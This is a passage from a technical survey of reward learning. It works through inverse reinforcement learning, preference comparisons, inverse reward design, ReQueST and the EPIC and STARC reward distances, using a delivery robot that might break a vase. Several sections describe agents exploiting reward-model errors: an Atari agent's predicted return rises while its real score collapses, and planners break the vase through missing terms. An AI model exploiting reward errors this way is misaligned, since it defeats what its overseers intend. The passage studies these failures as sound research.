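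Lee and colleagues leave robot control to future work, and it is a harder problem than choosing between two finished programs. A direct selector for the delivery robot would read the current state and two routes and predict which route has the higher return. It could avoid the glass-door error if it had learned from real trips, but those trips would still give it no information about a vase that never broke. It would also work for only one reward function, so if the owner raised the penalty for breaking the vase, it would need training on trips scored under the new reward.

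## Learning the reward from people

The delivery robot's owner knows that breaking the vase is bad, even though no recorded trip shows it. The owner can pass this on by carrying a few parcels while the robot watches, by judging which of two trips was better, or by writing a reward function that the robot treats as a clue. Each method gives the robot evidence about the reward, so the robot needs an assumption about how people's actions relate to what they want.

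### Demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, infers a reward function that would explain a demonstrator's policy. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that this requires a behavioural model, which specifies the policy a person with a given reward function would follow.

The simplest behavioural model assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally. Suppose the owner always carries parcels the long way round. With the robot's other rewards fixed, that is optimal for any vase penalty above 2, so penalties of 3 and 300 explain the behaviour equally well. But if furniture blocks the long route, a robot with a penalty of 3 takes the short route for a return of 3, while a robot with a penalty of 300 does not make the trip.

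A demonstrator who sometimes errs reveals more. The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that people choose better actions more often, with probabilities

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means a more consistent person. How often the owner makes a mistake then shows how costly the mistake is. Skalse and Abate prove that this policy determines the reward function except for two kinds of change. One is potential-based shaping. The other shifts reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Neither affects how the reward function ranks policies, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the model is right and the environment stays the same.

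The second kind of ambiguity matters when the environment changes. Suppose the vase falls half the time when the robot passes it, and the owner's true penalty for breaking it is 3. The average penalty is then the same as a flat 1.5 for each pass. Under either reward function, the short route is worth 4.5 and the long one 4, so the robot takes the short route. If the owner then buys a top-heavy vase that always falls, the short route is worth only 3 under the true reward function but still 4.5 under the flat penalty. A robot that learned the flat penalty therefore keeps taking the short route and breaks the vase.

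Skalse and Abate prove that no amount of such data guarantees the right optimal policy once the transition probabilities change. Even after a slight change, reward functions that fit the old behaviour equally well can be as far apart as the paper's distance measure allows. This is a worst-case result. A designer could exclude the flat charge by requiring the reward to depend only on whether the vase is intact, but the demonstrations do not supply that requirement. Without it, an engineer who updates the robot's world model cannot assume that the learned reward function still applies.

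Real people also depart from the behavioural model. If the learned reward function has to rank every policy correctly, the Boltzmann-rational model can be wrong only about the value of $\beta$. If the function only has to identify the best policies, it is enough that the person chooses the best actions most often in every state. An owner who habitually takes a scenic detour does not meet even this weaker condition.

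### Why simplicity does not settle the question

The robot could try to learn the owner's biases along with the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this fails without further assumptions. They write $p$ for the person's way of turning a reward function into behaviour, so that an explanation of the policy $\pi$ is a pair $(p, R)$ with

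$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For any reward function $R$, some $p$ satisfies this equation, because $p$ can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. All four explanations below predict every step of the owner's long route:

| What the owner wants | How the owner chooses |
|---|---|
| A quick delivery and an intact vase | Plans fairly well, with human biases |
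| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |
| To take exactly the steps they take | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| A slow delivery and a broken vase | Plans fairly well for the opposite of what they want |

Watching the owner for longer doesn't help, because the explanations agree about what the owner will do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule out the explanation that the owner wants nothing and follows a habit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The habit explanation adds only a line or two to that program, so it is among the simplest available.

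The explanation in which the owner wants the vase broken is about as simple as the sensible one. It reverses the sign of every reward in the sensible explanation and assumes that the owner pursues the opposite of what the reversed rewards favor. The two reversals cancel and add almost nothing to the length of the program.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character. The results assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones because it must specify human biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even without this claim, the sign reversal makes simplicity an inadequate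 guide, since the robot cannot tell whether the owner wants the vase intact or broken.

People infer one another's wishes all the time, so they must share some assumptions about which wishes and mistakes are reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough. One such assumption, already part of the Boltzmann-rational model, is that people tend to do what is good for them by their own standards. Inverse reinforcement learning can work well with such an assumption, but observing more behaviour cannot show that the assumption is right.

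### Comparisons

A demonstration requires someone who can do the task. To compare two attempts, a person only has to recognise the better one. The standard way to learn from comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as RENEW's formula for judgements of realism. If $G(\sigma)$ is the return that the reward model gives to a trip $\sigma$, the predicted probability that a person prefers trip 1 to trip 2 is

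$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{G(\sigma^1)}}{e^{G(\sigma^1)} + e^{G(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(\sigma^1) - G(\sigma^2))}}.$$

A reward model with no term for the vase assigns a return of 4 to the long route and 6 to the short one, so it predicts a probability of $1/(1+e^{2})$, or 12%, that the owner will prefer the long route. The owner does prefer it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the owner's actual answer, or 2.13 in this case. A vase penalty of 5 would lower the short route's return to 1, raising the probability to 95% and reducing the loss to 0.05. Because training minimises the loss, it pushes the reward model towards such a penalty.

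The size of the penalty depends on how consistent the answers are. If the owner prefers the long route in 90 comparisons out of 100, the best fit makes that route's return higher by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, which means a penalty of about 4.2. If the owner prefers it every time, a larger penalty always fits better, so the penalty grows until something else in the training stops it. An owner who always chooses the long route to protect a cheap vase could therefore produce a larger penalty than one who usually chooses it to protect an heirloom.

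A comparison of whole trips also doesn't show which step was bad. The reward model can learn to penalize breaking the vase or entering the corridor where it stood. If it penalizes the corridor and the owner moves the vase to the long route, the robot takes the long route and breaks the vase. Comparisons with the vase in different places would show which penalty is right, provided someone thinks to ask for them and the robot cannot influence the answers.

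### Reward modelling since 2018

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) bases a research programme on this kind of feedback. A reward model learns from a user's judgements while an agent learns to maximise the reward the model predicts, so the user conveys the goal and the agent learns how to achieve it. Researchers had already trained agents this way on Atari games and simulated movement tasks.

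The programme rested on the assumptions that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough with enough data, and that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Where even judging is too hard, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help the user to judge. A user training an agent to write fantasy novels, for example, would have other agents summarise the plot and check the characters' development. Leike and colleagues left open whether the helpers' mistakes would accumulate, and said that success was not guaranteed.

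Ibarz and colleagues trained a reward model on an Atari game, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's predicted return kept rising while its real score collapsed. Leike and colleagues recommended collecting feedback throughout training, so that the user could correct each loophole as the agent found it.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes reward modelling as a standard component of the systems that train language models on human feedback. The problem with frozen reward models remains, because they learn from one policy's outputs and then score the outputs of a policy that keeps moving away from the original one. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to outputs that the current policy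 is more likely to produce. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot tasks, but reweighting can't supply judgements about outputs that the original policy never produced.

Learning from an accurate reward model can also be slow. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy in small steps towards higher reward. They proved that learning is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal rewards to all the outputs a policy is likely to produce, even when the model ranks every pair correctly. Their lower bound on training time grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of those rewards, so reducing the variance 1,000-fold raises the bound tenfold.

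Small differences in learned reward can affect a planner much more than a policy gradient method. If a reward model scores a long route at 4.001 and a short one at 4.000, a policy gradient method gets almost no signal to prefer the long route, while a planner that picks the highest score takes it immediately. With a margin that small, a tiny error in the world model could reverse the planner's choice.

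### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same kind of inference to a reward function that a person has written. Designers choose a reward function with certain settings in mind and check that it works there. An agent should therefore treat the function as evidence about what its designer wanted in those settings, and stay uncertain about anything they did not include.

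The method represents a reward function as a list of weights $w$ on measured features $\phi$, such as parcels delivered, steps taken and vases broken. Write $\tilde w$ for the weights the designer wrote down and $w^*$ for the ones the designer really wants. The model assumes

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\,\right]\right),$$

where $\xi$ is the trip the robot would make in the designer's settings if it followed $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ says how good the designer is at the job. A designer is thus more likely to write weights that lead to trips they really want. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work back from $\tilde w$ to a probability for each possible $w^*$.

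Suppose the robot's designer tested it in a house without a vase. No trip there can break a vase, so the true weight on broken vases is always multiplied by zero. The designer would have been equally likely to write the same reward function whatever that weight was, so the robot learns nothing about the weight. A robot that takes the reward function literally would instead treat the missing term as a weight of 0.

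Suppose that three candidate reward functions fit the written one equally well. The first gives no penalty for anything that was absent from the test house. The second penalizes scuffing a rug, which happens on neither route. The third subtracts 5 for a broken vase.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| No extra charge | 6 | 4 |
| Charge for scuffing a rug | 6 | 4 |
| Charge of 5 for the vase | 1 | 4 |
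| Average of the three | 4.33 | 4 |
| Worst of the three | 1 | 4 |

A robot that maximises the average return takes the short route and breaks the vase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning for the average discards the uncertainty, because it is the same as planning with one average reward function. Here that function subtracts 1.67 for breaking the vase, less than the 2 needed to change the robot's route. A robot that plans for the worst case compares a return of 1 on the short route with 4 on the route that avoids the vase, so it spares the vase. As with the minimax rule for hidden rewards, this works only if the worst case is bad enough, which here means that at least one candidate reward function must subtract more than 2 for breaking the vase.

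Planning for the worst case also depends on which behaviour counts as zero. The table implicitly gives standing still a return of 0 under every candidate. If the designer instead measured each route against the short one, the short route would score 0 under all three candidates, and the long route would score −2, −2 and 3. The long route's worst case would then be −2, so the robot would take the short route even though the candidates haven't changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. The average behaviour in the designer's own settings worked best in their tests, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test maps.

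*Inverse Reward Design* tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world in which a robot has to reach a target. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, which the designer had not considered. In one version, the robot had a feature that identified lava, but the designer had not given it a meaningful weight. In another, two sensors agreed about the terrain on the training map, but on the test maps lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered the lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally.

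The harder versions had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers describing each cell. When the designer fitted a reward directly to those numbers, the method still reliably kept the robot out of the lava. It did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and the target, and then wrote a reward for the classifier's output. In that case, the method had to infer the reward from behaviour planned on already classified terrain, which made it harder to tell where the reward was uncertain.

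A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask its designer instead. They used simulated designers, and their reward functions were simple weighted sums. Their assumption that the written reward works in the settings the designer had in mind may not hold for real designers, since many participants in an experiment by Booth and colleagues wrote invalid reward functions for the task they were given. A low $\beta$ allows for random mistakes, but not for systematic ones such as judging each state separately.

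### Judging imagined trips

A world model lets a system get human feedback on harmful behaviour, such as breaking a vase, before carrying it out. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this called ReQueST. It first trains a generative model of the environment on recordings made without a user. It then generates hypothetical behaviour with this model and asks the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It trains several copies of a reward model on the labels and repeats the cycle until the user is satisfied. A planning agent acts on the learned reward only after this process ends.

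To compose a question, the system searches for the imagined trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau).$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory according to the generative model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the question has to be. The term $J$ measures how useful the answer would be, and it comes in four versions:

| What the system maximises | Why the answer helps |
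|---|---|
| Disagreement between copies of the reward model | Resolves cases the model is unsure about |
| Predicted reward | Exposes bad behaviour that the model scores highly |
| Negative predicted reward | Adds examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary data |
| Difference from earlier questions | Covers behaviour nobody has labelled yet |

For the delivery robot, a question chosen to maximise predicted reward would show the owner the short route, including the falling vase if the world model can predict it. The owner would label that step unsafe without a real vase breaking.

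In the clearest test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map while avoiding a trap. It started far from the trap during training and next to it during testing. ReQueST's reward model identified 100% of the unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods used feedback only on trajectories from the training environment, which rarely came near the trap. Their reward models identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents ended up in the trap 75% of the time.

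Reddy and colleagues designed this test to favour questions about unvisited places. They also wrote the map's dynamics by hand, and the system could place the agent anywhere when composing a question. The perfect score therefore shows that asking about the right states helps, but not that a *learned* world model can generate those states. A car-racing game tested this better, because the system learned its model from images. ReQueST again outperformed the comparison methods, but the researchers had to restrict it to trajectories that were possible under the model. Without this restriction, its questions were incomprehensible.

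When the navigation agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the other methods. Programs with access to the true reward simulated the user in every experiment, so the results don't show how well people would judge imagined behaviour. The researchers also set the trade-offs, assigning 1 to a good step and −10 to an unsafe one in the navigation task, and 10 and −1 in the racing game, so that part of the learned reward was still designed.

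### Why a low error is not enough

An engineer would normally test a reward model by measuring its average error on data like its training data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that passing such a test does not guarantee a good policy. Let $D$ be the distribution of states and actions in the data, and suppose the reward model $\hat R$ satisfies

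$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)|}{\text{range of } R}\right] \le \varepsilon.$$

The guarantee fails if the steps of some bad policy together make up less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, because a reward model can then meet the error limit and still make that policy optimal.

Suppose the delivery robot's rewards range from −10 to 10, and the four steps of the short route together make up 1 in 1,000 steps in the data because careful people rarely go that way. A reward model that predicts 10 on each of those four steps and is exactly right everywhere else has an average error of at most 20 / 1,000 = 0.02, or 0.1% of the range. That model would pass almost any test, but a planner using it expects a return of 40 from the short route, so it takes that route and breaks the vase.

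If every possible step appears in the data, a low enough average error guarantees a good policy, but the required error can be very small. An average error of $e$ allows an error of up to $e/p$ on a step that makes up a share $p$ of the data. To be sure of an error below 1 on a step that occurs once in 100,000, the engineer needs an average error below 0.00001. Choosing the data differently may not help. If there are 1,000 bad routes with no steps in common, at least one makes up no more than a thousandth of any dataset.

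Fluri and colleagues find similar problems when training penalises a policy for moving away from the one that produced the data, as language-model training usually does. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each output $y$ by a factor that grows exponentially with its predicted reward:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat R(y)/\lambda}.$$

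With $\lambda = 1$, overestimating an output's reward by 5 multiplies its weight by about 148. An output the original policy produced once in a million times stays rare, but one it produced once in a hundred times can become the most common. A planner that simply picks the highest predicted return lacks even this limit, because it doesn't weight its options by how likely they were under the original policy.

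The theorem shows that a bad reward model can pass the test, but not that training will produce one. Whether it does depends on how the network generalises to rare steps, which the average error barely measures. Searching for the plan with the highest predicted reward, as ReQueST does, is a more direct check. In the example, this search would show the owner the short route straight away, whereas only about one in 1,000 randomly sampled steps would come from that route.

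## Comparing a designed reward with a learned one

Suppose the delivery robot's engineer has two finished reward functions, and the planner can use either one. The first is a formula that gives +10 for a delivery, −1 for each step and −5 for a broken vase. The second is a reward model trained on the owner's comparisons of trips.

Designing a reward and learning one take different kinds of work. Yu and colleagues call manual reward engineering resource-intensive because experts have to turn a vague goal into exact terms. They consider it much more straightforward to ask people for demonstrations or preferences. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), people without expertise answered questions for 30 minutes, and the best resulting policies made a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip, a task for which the researchers had no reward function.

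People's answers are more useful when the system asks good questions. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), experts worked in sessions of about two hours. The trained policies earned an average true reward of 1,043 when the experts could compare whole groups of behaviours, and 648 when they compared pairs. *CRED* (2026) reports a study in which 25 participants followed instructions that defined a known reward function. In a navigation task, the median correlation between that function and the learned one ranged from 0.38 to 0.78, depending on how the system chose its questions.

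People can read a formula, but reading it may not tell them what an agent will do. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small version of the grid with food and water. The practitioners could consult an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They picked the function that trained better agents only 65% of the time, and 55% of the participants did no better than guessing. The researchers deliberately chose misleading functions, so practitioners may do better with ordinary ones.

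| | Designed reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Needs someone who can foresee trade-offs. After an hour's work, 16 of Booth and colleagues' 30 participants had an invalid reward function. Language models can write the code, but testing each version takes a training run. | Needs people who recognise good behaviour, for half an hour to two hours in the studies above. Poor questions waste much of that time. |
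| What people can read and audit | Every term and weight is visible, so an engineer can apply Knox and colleagues' checks before training. Muslimani and colleagues found that practitioners still misjudge formulas. | A network's weights mean little to a reader, so people have to audit its predictions. |
| Behaviour in unfamiliar states | The same formula applies everywhere, so an outcome without a term always counts as 0. | Training data barely limit the predictions. In one test, the error of supervised reward models rose by 138% in unfamiliar domains. |
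| Ease of exploitation by a planner | A planner can exploit missing terms and bad weights. Seven of nine driving reward functions ranked a crash above staying parked. | A planner can exploit whatever the judgements left out, and prediction errors too. Fluri and colleagues proved that a low average error does not rule this out. |
| Reuse on new tasks | An engineer can keep the terms that still apply, but the old weights may fail. Some of Booth and colleagues' reward functions worked only when food and water were close together. | A new task needs new judgements. Even on the old task, a reward learned from demonstrations comes with no guarantee once the environment changes. |
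| Correction after deployment | An engineer can change one weight and calculate the effect on known routes. | The owner can correct it without programming, but retraining may also spoil predictions that were right. |

The formula is better when a few measurable outcomes cover what the owner wants. The learned reward is better when people can recognise good behaviour but can't define it. The rows on errors don't favour either reward, because the agent can break the same vase whether the formula is missing a term or the learned reward makes a wrong prediction.

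### Policies trained on each kind of reward

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) compares policies trained on a written reward function with policies trained on learned copies of it. The agent, a point in a maze, had to get around a wall to reach a goal. The team learned one reward function from recorded rewards, one from comparisons and two from demonstrations, all in this maze. They then trained new policies on each reward function, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives the average return over nine training runs, always measured by the written reward function. Values closer to zero are better.

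| Reward used in training | Original maze | Changed maze |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from recorded rewards | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states only | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | −30.7 | −29.0 |

Two of the learned rewards did about as well as the written one, even in a maze they had not been trained on. In that maze, the reward learned from comparisons did better than the written reward by 1.55, even though the written reward was used to score both. An optimal policy for the written reward would score at least as high as any other policy, so this gap must come from imperfect training. Imperfect training could also explain the smaller gaps of 0.3 and 0.4 in the original maze, so they mean little.

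This comparison favours the designed reward, which was correct by definition. The experiment shows that a learned reward can replace a correct formula, but not which is better when the formula contains a mistake. To find out, researchers would have to give one group of people an hour to write a reward and another group an hour to make comparisons, then measure an outcome that neither group had access to.

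A program with access to the written reward also supplied all the training data. Real people are less consistent, though this may not matter much. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), policies trained on rewards learned from eight people's ratings were only slightly worse than those trained on rewards learned from simulated ratings.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

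An engineer can also compare two reward functions without training anything, but the average difference between their rewards at each step can be badly misleading. If the engineer multiplies all the robot's rewards by 10, every difference is large, but the robot still takes the same routes. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), the learned and true rewards had very different scales, with no effect on how well policies learned. Two functions can also differ very little and still rank all routes in opposite orders, as happens when one multiplies each reward by 0.001 and the other by -0.001.

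Potential-based shaping causes the same problem, since it changes the rewards without changing the best policy. Gleave and colleagues remove both effects with a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first works out $m(x)$, the average reward for leaving state $x$ with a random action and a random next state, and $\bar m$, the average of $m$ over random states. Then it replaces each reward with

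$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m.$$

This correction cancels any shaping terms.

Suppose the robot can be in the corridor or at the door. The first reward function gives 9 for a step that ends at the door and −1 for any other. The second doubles these rewards and adds shaping, with a potential of 20 at the door and 0 in the corridor. There is no discounting, and both places are equally likely.

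| Step | First reward | Second reward | First, corrected | Second, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor to corridor | −1 | −2 | −5 | −10 |
| Corridor to door | 9 | 38 | 5 | 10 |
| Door to corridor | −1 | −22 | −5 | −10 |
| Door to door | 9 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

Under the second function, the average reward is 18 for leaving the corridor, −2 for leaving the door and 8 overall. The corrected reward for moving from the corridor to the door is therefore 38 − 2 − 18 − 8 = 10. After the correction, the second column is exactly twice the first. EPIC removes the factor of two by using the correlation $\rho$ between the corrected rewards:

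$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Here $\rho = 1$, so the distance is 0. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and exactly opposite ones have a distance of 1.

Now suppose the learned reward leaves out the vase. The owner's true reward is −1 for entering the corridor, 9 for the door and −6 for the step that breaks the vase, while the learned one gives −1, 9 and −1. When rewards depend only on the state the agent enters, the correction subtracts a constant, as *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, so the distance depends only on the correlation between the two rewards. If the three kinds of step are equally common in the sample, the correlation is 0.94 and the distance is 0.17. If 800 of every 1,000 sampled steps end in the corridor, 199 at the door and 1 at the vase, the distance is 0.02. The robot still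 breaks the vase, even though this distance is smaller than that of the best learned reward in Gleave and colleagues' maze, which was between 0.026 and 0.036.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to show the same weakness. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant state, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 when measured on steps from an agent moving at random, and 0.00005 on steps from an expert. But policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, about as bad as those trained on the worst learned reward. Mixing random and expert behaviour produced enough steps near the distant state to raise the measured distance to 0.397.

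Their guarantee depends on the sample in the same way. If $\pi_R$ is the best policy under the true reward $R$ and $\pi_{\hat R}$ the best under the learned one, then

$$G_R(\pi_R) - G_R(\pi_{\hat R}) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

$G_R$ is the expected return under the true reward, and $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the typical size of a reward. If these policies take a step more often than it appears in the sample, $K$ must be at least the ratio of the two frequencies. For example, if the robot is certain to pass the vase at some point, and only 1 in 1,000 sampled steps passes it, $K$ is at least 1,000. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a distance of 0.02, the bound then allows a loss of 3,200 times the typical reward, so it gives the owner no protection.

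Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that this bound grows with the size of the rewards, which says little about how much is at stake between policies. They compare the loss with the range between the best and worst possible returns, and prove that EPIC gives no bound on that scale. Their own distances, called STARC, also cancel the second harmless change that Skalse and Abate described, which shifts reward among the possible results of an action without changing its average. One version first computes

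$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\right],$$

where $S'$ is the state that actually follows and $V$ is the value function of some fixed policy, such as acting at random. It then divides $c(R)$ by its overall size and measures how far apart the two results are.

A STARC distance $d$ is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies identically. If $R_2$ ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ can cost, under $R_1$, at most

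$$U\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1,R_2),$$

where $J_1$ is the expected return under $R_1$ and $U$ is a constant. There is also a lower bound of the same form, so a large distance means that some switch really is costly. The team tested this on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for this version of STARC and 0.778 for EPIC.

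Unlike EPIC's correction, STARC depends on how the environment behaves. In the example of the vase that falls half the time, the true reward function has a penalty of 3 for breaking the vase, and the learned one has a penalty of 1.5 for passing it. The STARC distance between them is 0 because they rank every policy the same way in that house. If the owner buys a vase that always falls, the distance is no longer 0. EPIC can distinguish the two functions even with the first vase, because it also compares the rewards for each possible result. EPIC therefore gives a better warning when the engineer plans to reuse a reward elsewhere.

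STARC is also hard to estimate from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance is 0. They suspect that noise always increases the estimated distance. The estimates still ranked their five reward functions correctly, but this may not hold for every task.

Computing either distance requires a reference reward function. The engineer doesn't have the true one, but can measure the distance between the designed and learned rewards. A large distance means at least one of them is wrong, without showing which. If the distance is small on a broad sample, the choice between them probably matters little, though they could still share a mistake, such as leaving out the vase.

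### Training a fresh agent

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by the performance of the agent trained alongside it. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, this test would have missed the failure of two rewards learned from demonstrations. The agents trained alongside those rewards had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as training on the designed reward. New agents trained on the finished rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

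McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this kind of failure in rewards learned from comparisons. The reward model and the original agent learned together, with new comparisons in each round. The team then froze the reward model and used it to train a second agent from scratch, as Ibarz and colleagues had done on Atari. They measured both agents by the true reward.

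Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A program made 2,000 comparisons based on the true reward. The team varied only how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, so its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five fresh agents on each. When the original agent trained longer, it did better but the fresh agents did worse.

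McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the comparisons explain this. An agent trained for 8 million steps soon runs well, so most of the comparisons show good running and few show a beginner's awkward movements. The reward model then learns to tell good running from slightly better running, but it gives little useful guidance to a new agent, which starts by falling over. Longer training did not have the same effect in a small grid world.

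A second grid world shows a fault that matters more for planning. It had an inside room with rewards of up to 10 and an outside room that the original agent seldom visited, so the reward model had little data on the outside room and sometimes predicted high rewards there. Some fresh agents did much better than the original one, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. In this test the team calculated a nearly optimal policy directly from the learned reward, as a planner with a perfect world model would.

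Averaging five reward models removed the failures in that grid world. The models had learned from different samples of the comparisons, so they tended to make different mistakes in the outside room. If one model predicts 30 for a cell and the other four predict 0, the average is 6, which is less than the 10 available inside. Averaging won't help if all five make the same mistake. The original agents did about equally well with one model or five, so testing only those agents would not have shown the improvement.

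These are small tasks with simple true rewards, and McKinney and colleagues don't know whether the same remedies work on a larger scale. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may come from the training algorithm even when the reward is fine.

A good result can be misleading too. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. A new agent trained on this reward correctly goes to A. If A is later out of reach, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. Retraining in several altered environments would catch more of these errors, as long as one of them blocks A.

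### Inspecting the plans that score best

With a model-based agent, the engineer can test candidate rewards with less effort by running the planner inside the world model with each one and having people look at the highest-scoring plans. ReQueST uses this kind of search to choose its questions, and the search also works as a final check on a hand-written reward function.

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) describes a similar comparison, used because the participants' true rewards were unknown. Each participant answered two sets of 20 questions, and the system learned a reward function from each set. It then computed the best trajectory under each function in 10 new environments, and the participant chose between the two. An engineer could compare a designed reward with a learned one in the same way, mainly in situations where the two rewards lead to different best plans.

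The owner would see at once if the formula's highest-scoring plan broke the vase, or if the reward model's highest-scoring plan left the parcel on a neighbour's doormat. The owner could miss these faults by only reading the formula or checking the reward model's average error, because the formula can look sensible and the average error can be low.

The test covers only the situations that people inspect. If a fault affects the best plan in 1% of starting situations, an engineer who checks 100 random ones has a 37% chance of missing it. Checking 300 reduces that to 5%. The test should also search for plans at least as thoroughly as the robot does, because otherwise the robot may find a plan that scores higher than any the engineer saw.

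Errors in the world model can make a bad plan look acceptable or a good reward function look faulty. If the model does not predict that the vase will fall, the short route looks harmless and the owner approves it. If the model predicts that the robot can roll through a glass door, any reward function that values fast delivery may favor that absurd plan. The owner should therefore judge separately whether the predicted events could happen and whether they would be welcome. Otherwise the engineer may change a good reward function to make up for a bad world model.

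### Judging a reward without the true one

Muslimani and colleagues turn people's judgements into a score for any reward function. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks them by return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. Without ties, it is

$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders.

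Suppose the robot's owner likes the long route best and would rather have no delivery than take the short route and break a vase. Without a vase penalty, the long route returns 4, no delivery returns 0 and the short route returns 6. Only one of the three pairs is in the right order, so the score is (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33. A penalty of 5 lowers the short route's return to 1. The robot then chooses the long route, but a broken vase still has a higher return than no delivery, so the score is 0.33. A penalty of 7 raises the score to 1. With a penalty of 5, the robot would break the vase if furniture blocked the long route, and watching its normal behaviour would not reveal this problem.

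The 11 practitioners picked the better reward function 93% of the time when they could see this score for each one, compared with 65% without it. Adding a chart of the two rankings raised their accuracy to 95%. In this small grid, scores based on 12 trajectories agreed closely with scores based on 1,200. But the expert's ranking came from the true score, so it lacked the inconsistencies of a real person's ranking. If nobody ranks a trip with a vase, the score cannot show that the vase is missing from the formula.

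In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (AAAI), Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) try to evaluate reward functions more finely using simple comparisons. Their method needs pairs of trajectories in which one is better than the other. It assumes that the better trajectories all come from an expert who acts optimally and the worse ones from a single weaker policy. It evaluates a reward without training a policy on it.

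The method first estimates $Q^E(s,a)$, the expert's value for each action, from the better trajectories. It then trains a policy $\pi_1$ to imitate the worse ones, and improves that policy in small steps:

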